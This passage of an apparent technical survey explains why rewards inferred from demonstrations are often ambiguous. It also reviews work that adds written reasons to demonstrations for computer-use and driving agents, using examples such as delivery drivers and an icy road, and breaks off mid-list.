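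In simulated tasks such as reaching, pushing and walking, the method did better than an earlier one that infers rewards from the situations in a demonstration. It also beat a simple rule that finds the most similar moment in the demonstration and repeats the action, which earned less than a fifth of the expert's reward in the more complex tasks. On the simplest reaching task, learners that chose what to practise nearly matched the expert. On walking and pushing, they did worse than learners that practised on the same kinds of goals as the test, which suggests that the method is still weak at choosing what to practise.

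The experts in these tests had trained with much the same algorithm as the learner, so they fitted its assumptions unusually well. In another experiment, the experts had instead learned to run forward or jump. The new method again did better than the earlier one, but the researchers first had to add height and speed to the list of possible goals.

The learner has to practise in the environment before it can use a demonstration, so it is not offline. A car that practised on the icy road would learn about the skids. But the method can explain a demonstration only by the demonstrator's goal, so if the car then saw a driver slow down on a road that looked dry, it could not infer that the driver had heard about ice.

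## Why the same choices fit many purposes

Many different rewards can usually explain an expert's behaviour, and more recordings of the same kind don't narrow them down. Some of these rewards are interchangeable in practice, but others would lead a learner to do the opposite of what the expert wanted.

### Rewards that leave behaviour unchanged

If every action in every situation has a reward of zero, all policies earn the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), the first formal treatment of the subject, characterised the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, which always includes the zero reward. To choose among the others, Ng and Russell looked for the reward under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Doubling a reward doubles the margin, so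 the method also needs a cap on the size of rewards (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). Researchers supply both the preference for wide margins and the cap, rather than inferring them from the recordings.

The noisily rational model rules out a constant reward for the delivery drivers, because they didn't split their trips evenly between the two routes. But the model cannot rule out a subtler change called *potential-based shaping*. Pick any number Φ(s) for each situation s, with zero for situations where a run ends, and replace each reward with

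R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next situation. In effect, the new reward adds a bonus for arriving somewhere and takes it back on departure.

For example, suppose a driver starts at a depot and can go straight to a customer, where the trip ends, or stop at a café on the way. Reaching the customer is worth 10, everything else is worth 0, and γ = 0.9. We then give the café a potential of 20 and the depot and customer potentials of 0.

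| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to customer | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 10 |
| Depot to café | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18 |
| Café to customer | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −10 |

Going straight to the customer is worth 10 under both rewards. The route through the café is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward and 18 + 0.9 × (−10) = 9 under the shaped one. So under either reward, a perfectly rational driver always goes straight to the customer, and a noisily rational one does so 73% of the time. But a driver with the original reward cares only about the delivery, while one with the shaped reward loves arriving at cafés and hates leaving them.

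Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potentials are chosen. The bonuses and charges along a run cancel out, except for the charge for leaving the starting point, which is the same for every route. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, shaping is the only change to the rewards that is guaranteed to keep the same policies optimal without further knowledge of the environment.

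### When the environment changes

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which differences between rewards can't be detected even with unlimited recordings. If the expert is noisily rational and the learner knows how noisy, shaping is one of them. Changes to the reward for events that can't occur in the recorded environment are another. The learner also can't detect changes in how an action's reward is divided among its possible results, as long as the average stays the same.

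Suppose a parcel sent by a certain route is equally likely to arrive on time or late. A reward of 10 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late averages 5, but so does a reward of −100 for arriving on time and 110 for arriving late. The driver picks the route before knowing the result, so only the average affects the choice.

A perfectly rational expert reveals even less than a noisy one, because the recordings show which action is best but not by how much. If the driver never stops at the café, the detour could be slightly or far worse than the direct route.

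A learner that only needs an optimal policy for the same environment can use any of these rewards, because they all lead to one. In a new environment, the choice of reward can matter a great deal. If the route improves and parcels arrive on time 90% of the time, the sensible reward gives it a value of 9 and the perverse one gives it a value of −79. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's consequences change, then for any chosen value, some reward that fits all the old behaviour gives the action that average reward in the new environment. The proof needs rewards that depend on an action's outcome. This ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the situation and the action, but that is an assumption about what the expert cares about.

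Shaping is safer, provided the learner has the whole shaped reward. Suppose roadworks trap any van that reaches the café. Under the original reward, going there is now worth nothing. The shaped reward gives the same answer, because it adds 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 for every step the van waits at the café. With discounting, these add up to −20 from the café onwards, so going there from the depot is worth 18 − 0.9 × 20 = 0. But nobody in the recordings waited at the café, so the recordings don't determine the −2. A learner that assumes zero instead will value the trip at 18 and drive into the trap.

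Observing the expert under different conditions can remove much of this ambiguity. Suppose some of the recorded drivers were in more of a hurry, with γ = 0.5. Under the original reward, the detour is worth only 5 to them, so they go straight to the customer 99% of the time. Under the shaped reward, the detour is worth 18 − 5 = 13, so they go straight only 5% of the time. Recordings of both groups would therefore show which reward is right. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that if noisily rational experts keep the same reward, observing them with two different values of γ, or in two environments that respond differently enough, determines the reward up to a constant.

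An offline learner can use this result if its recordings happen to cover such conditions. Someone must also know how the conditions differed and that the drivers' purpose stayed the same.

Villin and colleagues' method chooses the conditions itself. It cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations wherever they would be most informative. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The method suits a laboratory that can easily change an object's weight or a surface's friction, but not a learner whose recordings are already complete.

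A learner can find out more by asking people questions than by watching them. In the parcel example, if a customer says that on time is better than late, that rules out the perverse reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between pieces of behaviour, including single steps, determine the reward for everything that can happen, provided people's answers are noisy in the way the model assumes. Perfectly consistent answers would be less informative because they show only which option is better, while the frequency of mistakes shows how close the options are. An offline learner can't ask questions, but somebody could collect comparisons in advance and add them to the dataset.

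### Keeping every reward that fits

A learner can keep every reward compatible with the expert's behaviour instead of choosing one. Researchers call these rewards the *feasible reward set*. An older definition includes only rewards that make the expert's policy optimal in every situation, but recordings can't show what the expert would do in situations the expert never meets. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, therefore require only that the expert's policy earn the highest possible total reward from where runs start.

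That still leaves the actions nobody took. Suppose a driver always stops for fuel before a long trip. A natural guess at the reward is −1 for the stop and 10 for arriving, which gives a total of 9. This fits if a van that skips the stop runs dry. It doesn't fit if that van would have arrived anyway, because skipping the stop would then earn 10. Lazzati and colleagues sort candidate rewards into three groups:

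- **Certainly feasible:** the reward fits in every environment that is consistent with the data.
- **Certainly not feasible:** it fits in none of them.
- **Undecided:** it fits in some but not others, like the reward for the fuel stop.

The method takes expert recordings and a second set from somebody who may have tried other actions. A consistent expert always makes the same choice in a given situation, so one observation is enough to learn it, and the number of expert recordings needed doesn't depend on how precise the answer has to be. The second set is used to estimate what actions lead to, and halving the error takes about four times as much of this data. One version, PIRLO, also allows for errors in these estimates by considering every environment within a margin of them. With high probability, neither of the two certain groups then contains a mistake, though more rewards may end up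 undecided. PIRLO can also check rewards that other methods have produced.

Lazzati and colleagues' most important result for a learner with only expert recordings is negative, and it appears in a section called "A Bitter Lesson". If the expert is consistent and nobody else's actions are available, every certainly feasible reward must give the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any alternative. This is because an untried action might lead to the same place as the expert's, so that only the immediate reward separates them. If a driver stops for fuel, the learner can be certain of a reward only if stopping is at least as good in itself as driving on under that reward, so it cannot be certain that the driver puts up with the stop for the sake of arriving. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that this brings inverse reinforcement learning closer to behavioural cloning, with the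 same limitations.

Recordings of vans that skipped the stop and ran out of fuel would remove this restriction. These recordings don't have to come from experts, so an offline learner can use them. But the method assumes that nothing hidden affects the consequences, so it would fail on the icy road.

### When the expert may be making mistakes

All these results assume that the learner knows how the expert gets from a purpose to an action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use *planner* to mean whatever turns a reward into a policy, including all of a person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. An explanation of someone's behaviour is then a planner together with a reward, and it fits if the planner turns that reward into the observed policy.

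Suppose a driver always uses the 20-minute ring road instead of the 30-minute town road. At least three explanations fit this choice.

| Explanation | Reward for ring road | Reward for town road | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to save time and plans well | −20 | −30 | Picks the highest reward |
| Wants to waste time and plans backwards | 20 | 30 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Wants nothing and follows a rule | 0 | 0 | Always takes the ring road |

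Changing the environment distinguished the café lover from the ordinary driver, but it doesn't help here. If roadworks make the ring road slower, the driver who wants to save time switches to the town road. So does the driver who wants to waste time but picks whatever serves that goal least, because the worst choice for one goal is always the best choice for its opposite. The rule follower needs a longer rule, such as "take the ring road unless there are roadworks", but every policy has a rule that reproduces it. Every possible reward fits every possible policy, since the planner might ignore the reward.

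Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so no further observation could help. They also use an earlier theorem to show that if the learner makes no assumptions about the planner, then however it acts, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Even when a person reasons well, different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same choice. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker and has a hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice stays in, so the better hand will take the money. She may want to win and be relying on the odds. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him by flattering his ego, and believe from his confidence that he has the cards. Both explanations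 fit her choice, though the goals are opposites. A recording of the game does not include her goal or her reading of Bob, which are both part of θ.

If Alice were a computer program, someone could read its code to see whether it estimates the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but only if the names in it mean what they appear to mean. For a human player, someone would first have to work out which brain activity represents what.

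### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any explanation that fits can be turned into the policy with one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward". No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
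2. The explanation without a goal consists of the policy and a short instruction to ignore the reward, so it is hardly longer than the policy.
3. It is therefore almost as short as any explanation that fits can be.

Suppose the policy takes 10,000 bits to describe and each extra instruction takes 50. Then every explanation that fits takes at least 9,950 bits, and the one without a goal takes at most 10,050.

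A sensible explanation of a real person is probably much longer, because it has to specify the strength of each bias. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and may change their minds, so even complete knowledge of the policy doesn't determine these details. If the sensible explanation takes 11,000 bits and each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, the one without a goal gets at least 2⁹⁵⁰ times as much weight.

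Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this extra length but leave it as a conjecture. Even if the conjecture is false, the explanation with the opposite goal is still a problem. It differs from the sensible one only by two minus signs, so the two are about equally long, just as "pick the highest" is no shorter than "pick the lowest". One might be a few bits shorter, but it won't necessarily be the one with the true goal.

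Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the explanation without a goal, which runs about as fast as the policy. Penalising only complicated rewards favours a reward of zero. Penalising only complicated planners favours one that always takes the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person did. Ortega's simplicity-weighted learner avoids the problem because it predicts actions rather than rewards, and all these explanations predict the same actions.

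### Assuming how people go wrong

People routinely judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. In the maze experiment by Baker and colleagues, people who watched a figure move presumably assumed it was trying to reach its goal by a sensible route. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs *normative assumptions*. They argue that people must share some of them and can't have learned them from observation alone. A learner also needs such assumptions, and the usual choice is noisy rationality, though psychology offers more realistic models of how people make decisions.

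Someone might prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. No fixed γ per day explains both choices, because the first requires γ to be below 100/110 and the second requires it to be above. A learner that assumes a fixed γ has to treat one choice as a mistake or invent a difference in what the person wants. But if people divide the value of money by 1 + 0.2t for a delay of t days, both choices follow from the same desire for money. $100 today is then worth 100 and $110 tomorrow about 92, while $100 in 30 days is worth about 14.3 and $110 in 31 days about 15.3.

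Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely accurate, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the inferred reward. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models led to large errors in the reward, although the errors shrank as the models improved. Being wrong about which options a person had can also be disastrous. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

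An offline learner can assume a model of human error, since doing so requires no practice and no questions. The recordings can rule out some models, such as a fixed γ for somebody who reliably makes both choices about money, but they can't confirm one, because a wrong model paired with a wrong reward may fit just as well.

Questions are less useful when the planner is unknown, because answering is also a choice. Someone who chooses the opposite of what they want might also say the opposite. Asking people how rational they are has the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people describe their values.

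### Settling for good predictions

Skalse and Abate note that when the aim is imitation, an inferred reward doesn't have to match the demonstrator's real intentions as long as it helps the learner imitate. A learner trying to find out what somebody wants does need a reward that matches that person's intentions.

Some of the evidence for current methods is about how well they predict behaviour. Sheng and colleagues built the expert in their simulated grid themselves, so they could compare the values their method inferred with the true ones. They had no true reward for the mice in the maze, and their main score was how well the method predicted held-out behaviour. A good prediction score can't distinguish between the three explanations of the driver's behaviour, because they all lead to the same predictions.

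Accepting any reward that predicts well makes the learner's task easier without adding data, so it works offline. It also meets Ortega's condition that a supplied explanation should account for the expert's choices.

A wrong explanation becomes dangerous when the learner tries to do better than the expert. Suppose the learner has concluded that the driver wants to waste time but plans backwards, choosing the actions that waste the least. If it keeps the inferred reward but corrects the planning, it will always take the slowest route. Keeping the backwards planner as well avoids this, but then the learner only does what the driver would have done.

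## Writing in the demonstrator's missing thoughts

A learner can predict a driver's route well and still be wrong about what the driver wants. The same risk applies to a newer method that explains actions in ordinary sentences. A language model takes a recording and writes the reasoning the person might have gone through before each action. The learner trains on these thoughts and the actions together, and when it later works on its own, it writes a thought before acting.

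If ψ is the written thought, training minimises

−Σ [log π(ψ | s) + log π(a | s, ψ)].

This is behavioural cloning with a longer target to imitate. ψ is readable, unlike the numerical labels of latent-variable methods, and no list of goals has to be fixed in advance.

### A reason for every click

*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) started from 312 recordings of people doing tasks on Windows computers. Two people made the recordings in one day, using a program that saved a screenshot and the mouse or keyboard action at each step. Each recording came with a task description, which they could revise afterwards to match what they had done. The recordings therefore included the purpose of each task but not the reasons for individual actions.

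To fill in those reasons, He and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. For each step it received:

- the task description
- the earlier actions, with the thoughts it had already written for them
- the action the person took next, and the name of the button or menu if it was a click
- the screenshot from just before the action, with red marks showing where the person clicked or dragged

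The model is prompted to write the thoughts behind the click as if it had made the click itself. It should say what is on the screen, judge whether the last action worked and assess the progress so far. It must write as if thinking in real time, without hindsight, and must not mention the red marks, because the demonstrator never saw them. For a click on a slide program's Insert menu, the model might write that the right slide is open, the table is still missing, and the Insert menu probably has the option to add one.

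He and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, on the human recordings with these thoughts added. Its success rate on 141 Windows tasks rose from 14.9% to 17.2%, a gain of about three tasks. Their final system reached 36.0%, above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own 32.6%.

Most of that gain came from a second addition. At each recorded step, Claude received the screenshot, the task and the history, but not the person's action, and proposed its own thought and next action. It did this nine times per step, which brought the total to 27,000 training examples. Claude wrote these thoughts before choosing an action, as the learner will have to, whereas it wrote the reconstructions of the person's thoughts to explain an action it had already seen.

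The human recordings still mattered, because they supplied sensible situations for Claude to think about. When Claude did the same 312 tasks alone, ten times each, a learner trained on the results reached only 26.2%. He and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that accumulate as Claude works through a whole task. They did not train a learner on the human actions without thoughts, so it is unclear how much of the first small gain came from the reconstructed reasons.

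### Separating the thoughts from the rest

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, worked on a larger scale, with 22,625 recorded tasks on three operating systems. A learner trained on about 27,000 recordings as bare pairs of screenshots and actions succeeded at only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. Their full method reached 18.5% with a similar number of recordings, but it added other kinds of training data along with the thoughts, so the thoughts alone may not explain the difference.

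A narrower comparison changed only the thoughts added to the recordings. The learner scored 11.5% with short thoughts and 15.3% with longer ones that also included a review of earlier steps. To produce the longer thoughts, a model compared the screenshots before and after each action and judged whether the action had been right. Training skipped the steps the model judged wrong, but the thought for the next step could include what had gone wrong and how to fix it. This use of hindsight is fair because the learner can also see the result by the next step. Wang and colleagues suspect the gain comes from better self-correction.

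Their trained model did nearly as well when it wrote only a brief description of its next action (16.9%) as when it wrote a full thought first (18.5%). Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on the thoughts, and less from writing them out before acting.

Two other experiments include the comparison that He and colleagues left out. In *MIRAGE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to operate Android phones. The model succeeded at 42.9% of the test tasks before this training, 31.0% after training on actions alone, and 52.6% after training on written thoughts and actions. The gap of more than 20 points between the two trained versions overstates what the thoughts add, because the original model already wrote about 100 tokens per step, and training on bare actions probably removed this useful behavior. Some of the training data also came from exploring the same set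 of phone tasks used for testing.

In *Dyna-Think*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 as the demonstrator. This model writes out its reasoning before it acts, so the reasoning did not have to be reconstructed. They trained one learner on successful runs with the reasoning included and another on the same runs without it. The untrained model succeeded at 14.2% of tasks, the learner trained without reasoning at 17.1%, and the learner trained with it at 20.9%. The difference between the two learners came entirely from applications that appeared in the training data. On two applications that did not, both learners scored 11.8%.

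### Thoughts that have nothing to do with the action

R1's reasoning is long and often digresses. In preliminary tests, Yu and colleagues found that training on thoughts containing knowledge or predictions unrelated to the final action made the learner worse, though they give no figures. In their main experiment, they used GPT-4o to shorten R1's text to the reasoning, the action, and a prediction of what that action would do. The learner trained on the shorter thoughts succeeded at 22.6% of tasks, compared with 20.9% for the learner trained on the full text, and wrote about half as much.

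The saving in length is better established than the gain in success. The averages come from three runs each, with a standard deviation of 1.0. If a task counts as solved when any of the three attempts succeeds, the full thoughts did slightly better than the shorter ones, at 36.2% against 35.6%. Wang and colleagues saw a similar small effect. Their model did a little worse (17.6%) when it described the whole screen before thinking, and they noticed that these descriptions listed many things irrelevant to the next step.

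An annotator that knows the demonstrator's action can tell which parts of a crowded screen matter. Without that knowledge, it would have to describe everything or guess.

Yang and colleagues went further and replaced written thoughts with internal vectors, which are lists of numbers inside the network. Their learner first trains on written thoughts that describe what is on the screen, why an action makes sense, and what the next screen will look like. Training then replaces this text with nine vectors, which the network refines together in three rounds. A second network has to predict features of the next screenshot from these vectors, and training adjusts the vectors to make that possible.

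This version also succeeded at 52.6% of the phone tasks, and it produced 31 tokens per step. Its success rate fell to 48.2% without the prediction of the next screen, and to 32.8% with three vectors instead of nine. The correct answer for the prediction task, the next screenshot, comes from the recording and not from an annotator. The task trains ψ to account for what follows an action, which is the second of the two conditions in Ortega's 2024 note, but only for actions that somebody took. However, no one can read the result and object to it.

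### Guessing the thinking behind a text

Ordinary writing also records decisions but omits most of the reasons for them. Mathematicians, for example, rarely explain in a published proof why they tried that approach. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat text as the visible result of hidden thinking and train a language model to fill it in.

Let X be a passage, usually a few sentences, and Z the thought behind it. One model learns two tasks. When the thought comes after the passage in the training text, the model learns q(Z | X), which is guessing what the writer was thinking. When the thought comes first, it learns p(Z) and p(X | Z), which is having a thought and then writing the passage. GPT-4o-mini supplies the first batch of thoughts. After that, the model improves its own guesses in a loop:

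1. Draw several candidate thoughts for each passage from q(Z | X).
2. Give each candidate the weight w = p(Z) × p(X | Z) / q(Z | X).
3. Choose one candidate at random, in proportion to the weights.
4. Train the next model on the passages with their chosen thoughts, and start again.

This is a form of *expectation-maximisation*, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. It alternates between guessing the hidden variables (steps 1 to 3) and refitting the model as if the guesses were right (step 4).

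One of Ruan and colleagues' test problems asks for the greater of two consecutive squares that differ by 35. Suppose the passage is the answer, 324, and the model has drawn three candidate thoughts, with these invented probabilities.

| Candidate thought | Before seeing the answer, p(Z) | Answer given the thought | After seeing the answer, q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2n + 1 = 35, so n is 17 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
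| It must be 324 | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.0019 |
| Puzzles often use squares | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.0025 |

The loop picks the first thought 93% of the time. The second predicts the answer even better, but it gets a low weight because hardly anyone would think it before knowing the answer. The third comes to mind easily but doesn't explain the answer.

Ruan and colleagues first tested the value of the thoughts without the loop. They further trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on a limited collection of mathematical web pages. All versions used the same amount of training computation. The scores are percentages on MATH, a set of competition problems.

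| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| The same pages, repeated | 5.74 |
| New pages throughout | 11.18 |
| Pages that GPT-4o-mini rewrote with reasoning added | 19.36 |
| Original pages with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts inserted | 25.38 |

Some of the gain over raw text must come from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge of mathematics, but the same model also wrote the rewritten pages, which scored lower. When Ruan and colleagues mixed the same thoughts with unrelated passages, the score was 22.38, so matching each thought to its own passage also helped.

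In the loop, GPT-4o-mini wrote thoughts only for a small starting set, and the model wrote them for the main collection. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds, or four when the model also had some direct training on such problems. The models did better than those trained on raw text with the same amount of computation. Drawing more candidates per passage, up to eight, also helped. But scores on simpler word problems fell from round to round, possibly because so much mathematical text had weakened the model's grasp of ordinary language. Scores no longer fell after direct training on word problems.

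None of these scores measures whether the demonstrators had the thoughts. The weights come from the model's own probabilities, so the loop favours thoughts that are likely under the model and improve its predictions.

### Reasons written after the fact

An annotator that already knows the action can find a reason for it, whether or not that was the demonstrator's real reason. How much harm this does depends on how the learner uses the reason, and a short calculation gives part of the answer.

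Suppose the annotator writes thought ψ with probability q(ψ | s, a). The training data then contain each combination of thought and action with probability

P(ψ, a | s) = P(a | s) × q(ψ | s, a).

A learner that fits the data perfectly reproduces these combinations. To find how often it takes action a, we add up over all the thoughts that could precede it:

Σ P(a | s) × q(ψ | s, a) = P(a | s),

because the probabilities of the different thoughts add up to 1. The learner takes each action exactly as often as a plain clone would. This is true whether the annotator writes the truth, plausible fiction or nonsense.

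On the icy road, an annotator might write "there could be ice" whenever a driver slowed and "the road is dry" whenever one did not. The trained car has no input that distinguishes the two cases, so it generates "there could be ice" at random on one pass in five and slows down on those passes. It skids on 8% of its trips, the same as the plain clone, and differs only in producing a reason each time.

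The gains in the experiments must therefore come from compensating for the limits of real data and real models. A thought such as "tables are under Insert" supplies general knowledge that a learner would otherwise have to extract from many recordings, and it splits one hard prediction into two easier ones. Both effects help when examples are scarce, but neither reveals a fact that only the demonstrator knew. Computer tasks are well suited to adding thoughts this way because the instruction states the goal and the screen shows most of what the person was reacting to.

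Over a whole run, the calculation also requires that the annotator use nothing that happened after the action. Suppose a driver slows down on a quiet street, and two seconds later a child runs into the road. An annotator who has watched the whole clip writes that the driver slowed because of the child, but the learner's cameras show no child when the driver slows. If one such clip in ten ends this way, a learner that fits the data will write that there is a child on one quiet street in ten, whether or not there is one. It may then treat that sentence as fact when it makes its next decision, which is a verbal form of self-delusion.

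One result suggests that writing thoughts with information the learner won't have later can sometimes be harmless. When their learner failed a task, Yu and colleagues added the benchmark's success criteria to the instruction and let it try again. They kept the successful attempts, deleted the hint and trained on what remained. Over five rounds, this worked better than training only on unaided successes, even though a model that had read the hint wrote the thoughts. But these actions had been tried and had succeeded, and the criteria mostly make explicit what is already in the instruction. A forecast of ice is different because nothing the learner sees implies it.

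### Keeping the future out of drivers' reasons

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model from NVIDIA that writes a "chain of causation" before it predicts the car's path. For example, it might write that the car is stopping because of a stop sign and another car already in the junction. The paper criticises earlier collections of driving explanations because labellers saw the whole video and cited events that had not yet happened when the driver acted.

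Its own labelling has two stages. Human labellers first watch only the two seconds before a decision and list anything that could affect it, such as a pedestrian, a traffic light or a bend. They then watch the next six seconds, choose the driver's decision from a fixed list, and explain it using only the items they listed in the first stage and any relevant route instructions or traffic rules. For sudden reactions, the first clip usually ends half a second before the car begins to respond. If nothing on the labeller's list explains the decision, they must mark the cause as "UNOBSERVED" and say why. Language models such as GPT-5 label most of the data by a similar procedure. The full set has 700,000 video segments.

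The first stage prevents labellers from inventing a cause to fit the action, but they still see the action before choosing among the listed causes. If a driver slows for forecast ice just before a gentle bend, the bend is a listed cause and seems sufficient, so nobody marks the cause as unobserved.

The tests measure the average distance between the driver's path over the next six seconds and the closest of the model's six predicted paths. On difficult scenes, a small version trained on paths alone had an error of 0.994. A version that first named the car's movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", had an error of 0.928. With written causes, the error was 0.868. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from putting the movement into words, without any reasons.

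Another comparison shows how much it helps to record part of θ. On ordinary scenes, written causes reduced the small model's error from 0.971 to 0.955. Giving the model the planned route instead, which the driver knew but the cameras did not show, reduced the error to 0.834, an improvement more than eight times as large. Written causes also helped more once the model had the route, reducing the error from 0.834 to 0.794.

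### How to test a supplied thought

The usual check is to ask a judge whether the reason makes sense. For *Alpamayo-R1*, GPT-5 answered true-or-false questions about each explanation, such as whether the stated cause was present and could have led to the decision. It agreed with people 92% of the time. The structured explanations scored more than twice as high as free-form ones. But neither GPT-5 nor the people knew why the driver had braked, so they could judge only whether a reason was plausible.

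A stricter test would hide the action. A second model could receive the situation and the thought and try to predict what the person did. Thoughts that name the action, such as "I'll click Save", would pass too easily, so the score has to take into account how likely the thought was beforehand. Ruan and colleagues' weight does this, and for a demonstration it would be

P(ψ | s) × P(a | s, ψ) / q(ψ | s, a).

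Thoughts can also be wrong about what happens next, and these errors are easier to check. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the predictions from their learners' thoughts and compare them with the screen that followed. One learner's predictions were right 38.9% of the time, and further training it to criticise its own predictions raised this to 55.7%. The models they tested succeeded more often on tasks where their predictions were more accurate, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.45. A correct prediction shows that the thought contains knowledge of how the computer works. It is weaker evidence of motive, since a person who clicked Save for an unusual reason would get the same dialogue box.

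We can test a proposed motive against other recordings. If drivers slowed on the icy stretch because of a fixed speed camera, they should slow on every pass, but they slow on only one in five. This test would not rule out a carsick passenger in one car out of five. Old weather reports for the dates of the recordings could distinguish that explanation from ice, but anyone who had those reports could simply add them to the training data.

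A learner that writes out its thoughts may not use them when it acts. Training on written causes can produce a model that cites things not in the scene, or whose actions don't match its text. NVIDIA's team therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards consistency. A program checks whether the predicted path has the car braking or turning, and the reward is 1 if this matches the model's text and 0 if it does not. Even a perfect match would not show that the text caused the action. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part of the model that draws the path has access to the processed camera images as well as the written causes, so it could ignore the text. Researchers could test this by replacing the text, keeping the images the same, and checking whether the path changes.

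### When a false reason is good enough

*Alpamayo-R1* defends imperfect labels on the grounds that causes in traffic are often ambiguous, even careful labellers disagree, and automatic labels are valuable because there are enough of them to improve driving. This is reasonable for a learner that has to do the same task under the same conditions. Vuorio and colleagues' proof, after all, lets a recording's serial number stand in for the hidden intention. A made-up thought is useful if it helps a program find the right menu, even if the person clicked out of habit.

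A false reason causes problems when somebody relies on its content. An investigator who reads a car's explanation after a crash needs to know what the car responded to, and an explanation learned from an annotator's guesses could point to the wrong cause. False reasons also lead to mistakes when conditions change. If an annotator mistook the supervisor's request to the packer for a rule that "blue aprons go to the side", a robot trained on that reason would put every blue apron aside a week later and pack the batch the supervisor wanted held back.

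In that case the annotator should have written that the reason was not visible. The robot would still not know which batch to hold back, but it would not have learned a rule about blue. The people collecting the recordings could also use a cluster of "UNOBSERVED" marks at one place to see where information is missing and decide whether to add a sensor, save the supervisor's messages or ask the packer.

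## How stated reasons change what is learned from demonstrations

An outside annotator can only guess why the packer set a batch aside, but the supervisor who asked her to do it could write the reason down. Researchers have begun to test what a learner gains when the reasons come from someone who knows what the demonstrations are meant to teach.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) present *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* as a complement to Ortega and colleagues' argument that recordings cannot replace a teacher. They look for cases in which recordings are enough.

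### Recordings of an expert who experiments

Each round of their first task has five quantities, A to E, linked by a new causal diagram. The player has five steps to experiment by setting a quantity and seeing how the others change, and then has to make one named quantity as large as possible. The expert sets each quantity once, works out the diagram from the results and picks the best action. The learner is a behavioural clone with a memory, and it has an unlimited supply of the expert's rounds to copy.

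In the recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly, though a common cause could make them correlate. In the test rounds, the strongest influence on E ran through D. The clone still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's much more closely than they matched any of the simpler rules that could also have done fairly well, such as repeating whichever experiment had produced the highest value of E. In a version with ten quantities, where a cue marked five as relevant, the clone also experimented correctly on combinations it had never seen the expert test.

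The clone succeeded because it had learned a procedure for finding causal links rather than a list of links. It had to carry out that procedure itself because watching the quantities at test time was not enough.

This does not contradict Ortega and colleagues, because the expert had no hidden intention. At the start of each round, the expert knew as little about the diagram as the learner did, and the recording contains everything the expert found out. The order of the experiments also did not depend on the diagram, so a clone that treats its own experiments as evidence about the diagram is not misled. Schmied and colleagues' language model later copied the UCB algorithm successfully for much the same reason.

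In a comparable set of driving recordings, people who had not heard a forecast would tap the brakes on an empty stretch and choose a speed to suit the grip. A clone could learn from them to do the same on other roads. The drivers on the icy road had no need to test the grip, so their recordings contain no tests to copy.

### How an explanation can break a tie

Lampinen and colleagues' other tasks use images of objects that differ in shape, colour and texture. In each round, the player earns a reward for picking up the object that is unique in one particular feature. The player can first experiment with a magic wand that changes an object's features.

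During training, the learner also had to predict explanations such as "correct, the latent feature is shape, and this object is uniquely square". This adds a term to the usual cloning loss,

−Σ [log π(a | h) + λ log q(e | h)],

where h is the history, e is the explanation, q is the probability the learner gives to it, and λ sets how much the explanations count. The learner never receives an explanation as input, so it needs none when it plays. Without this extra task, it learned the game less readily.

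In another version there is no wand, and the recordings cannot show which feature counts. Suppose that a scene contains three blue dotted circles and a red striped square, and the expert picks the square. It is the odd one out in all three features, as the expert's choice is in every recorded scene. The test separates them:

- a red dotted circle, unique in colour
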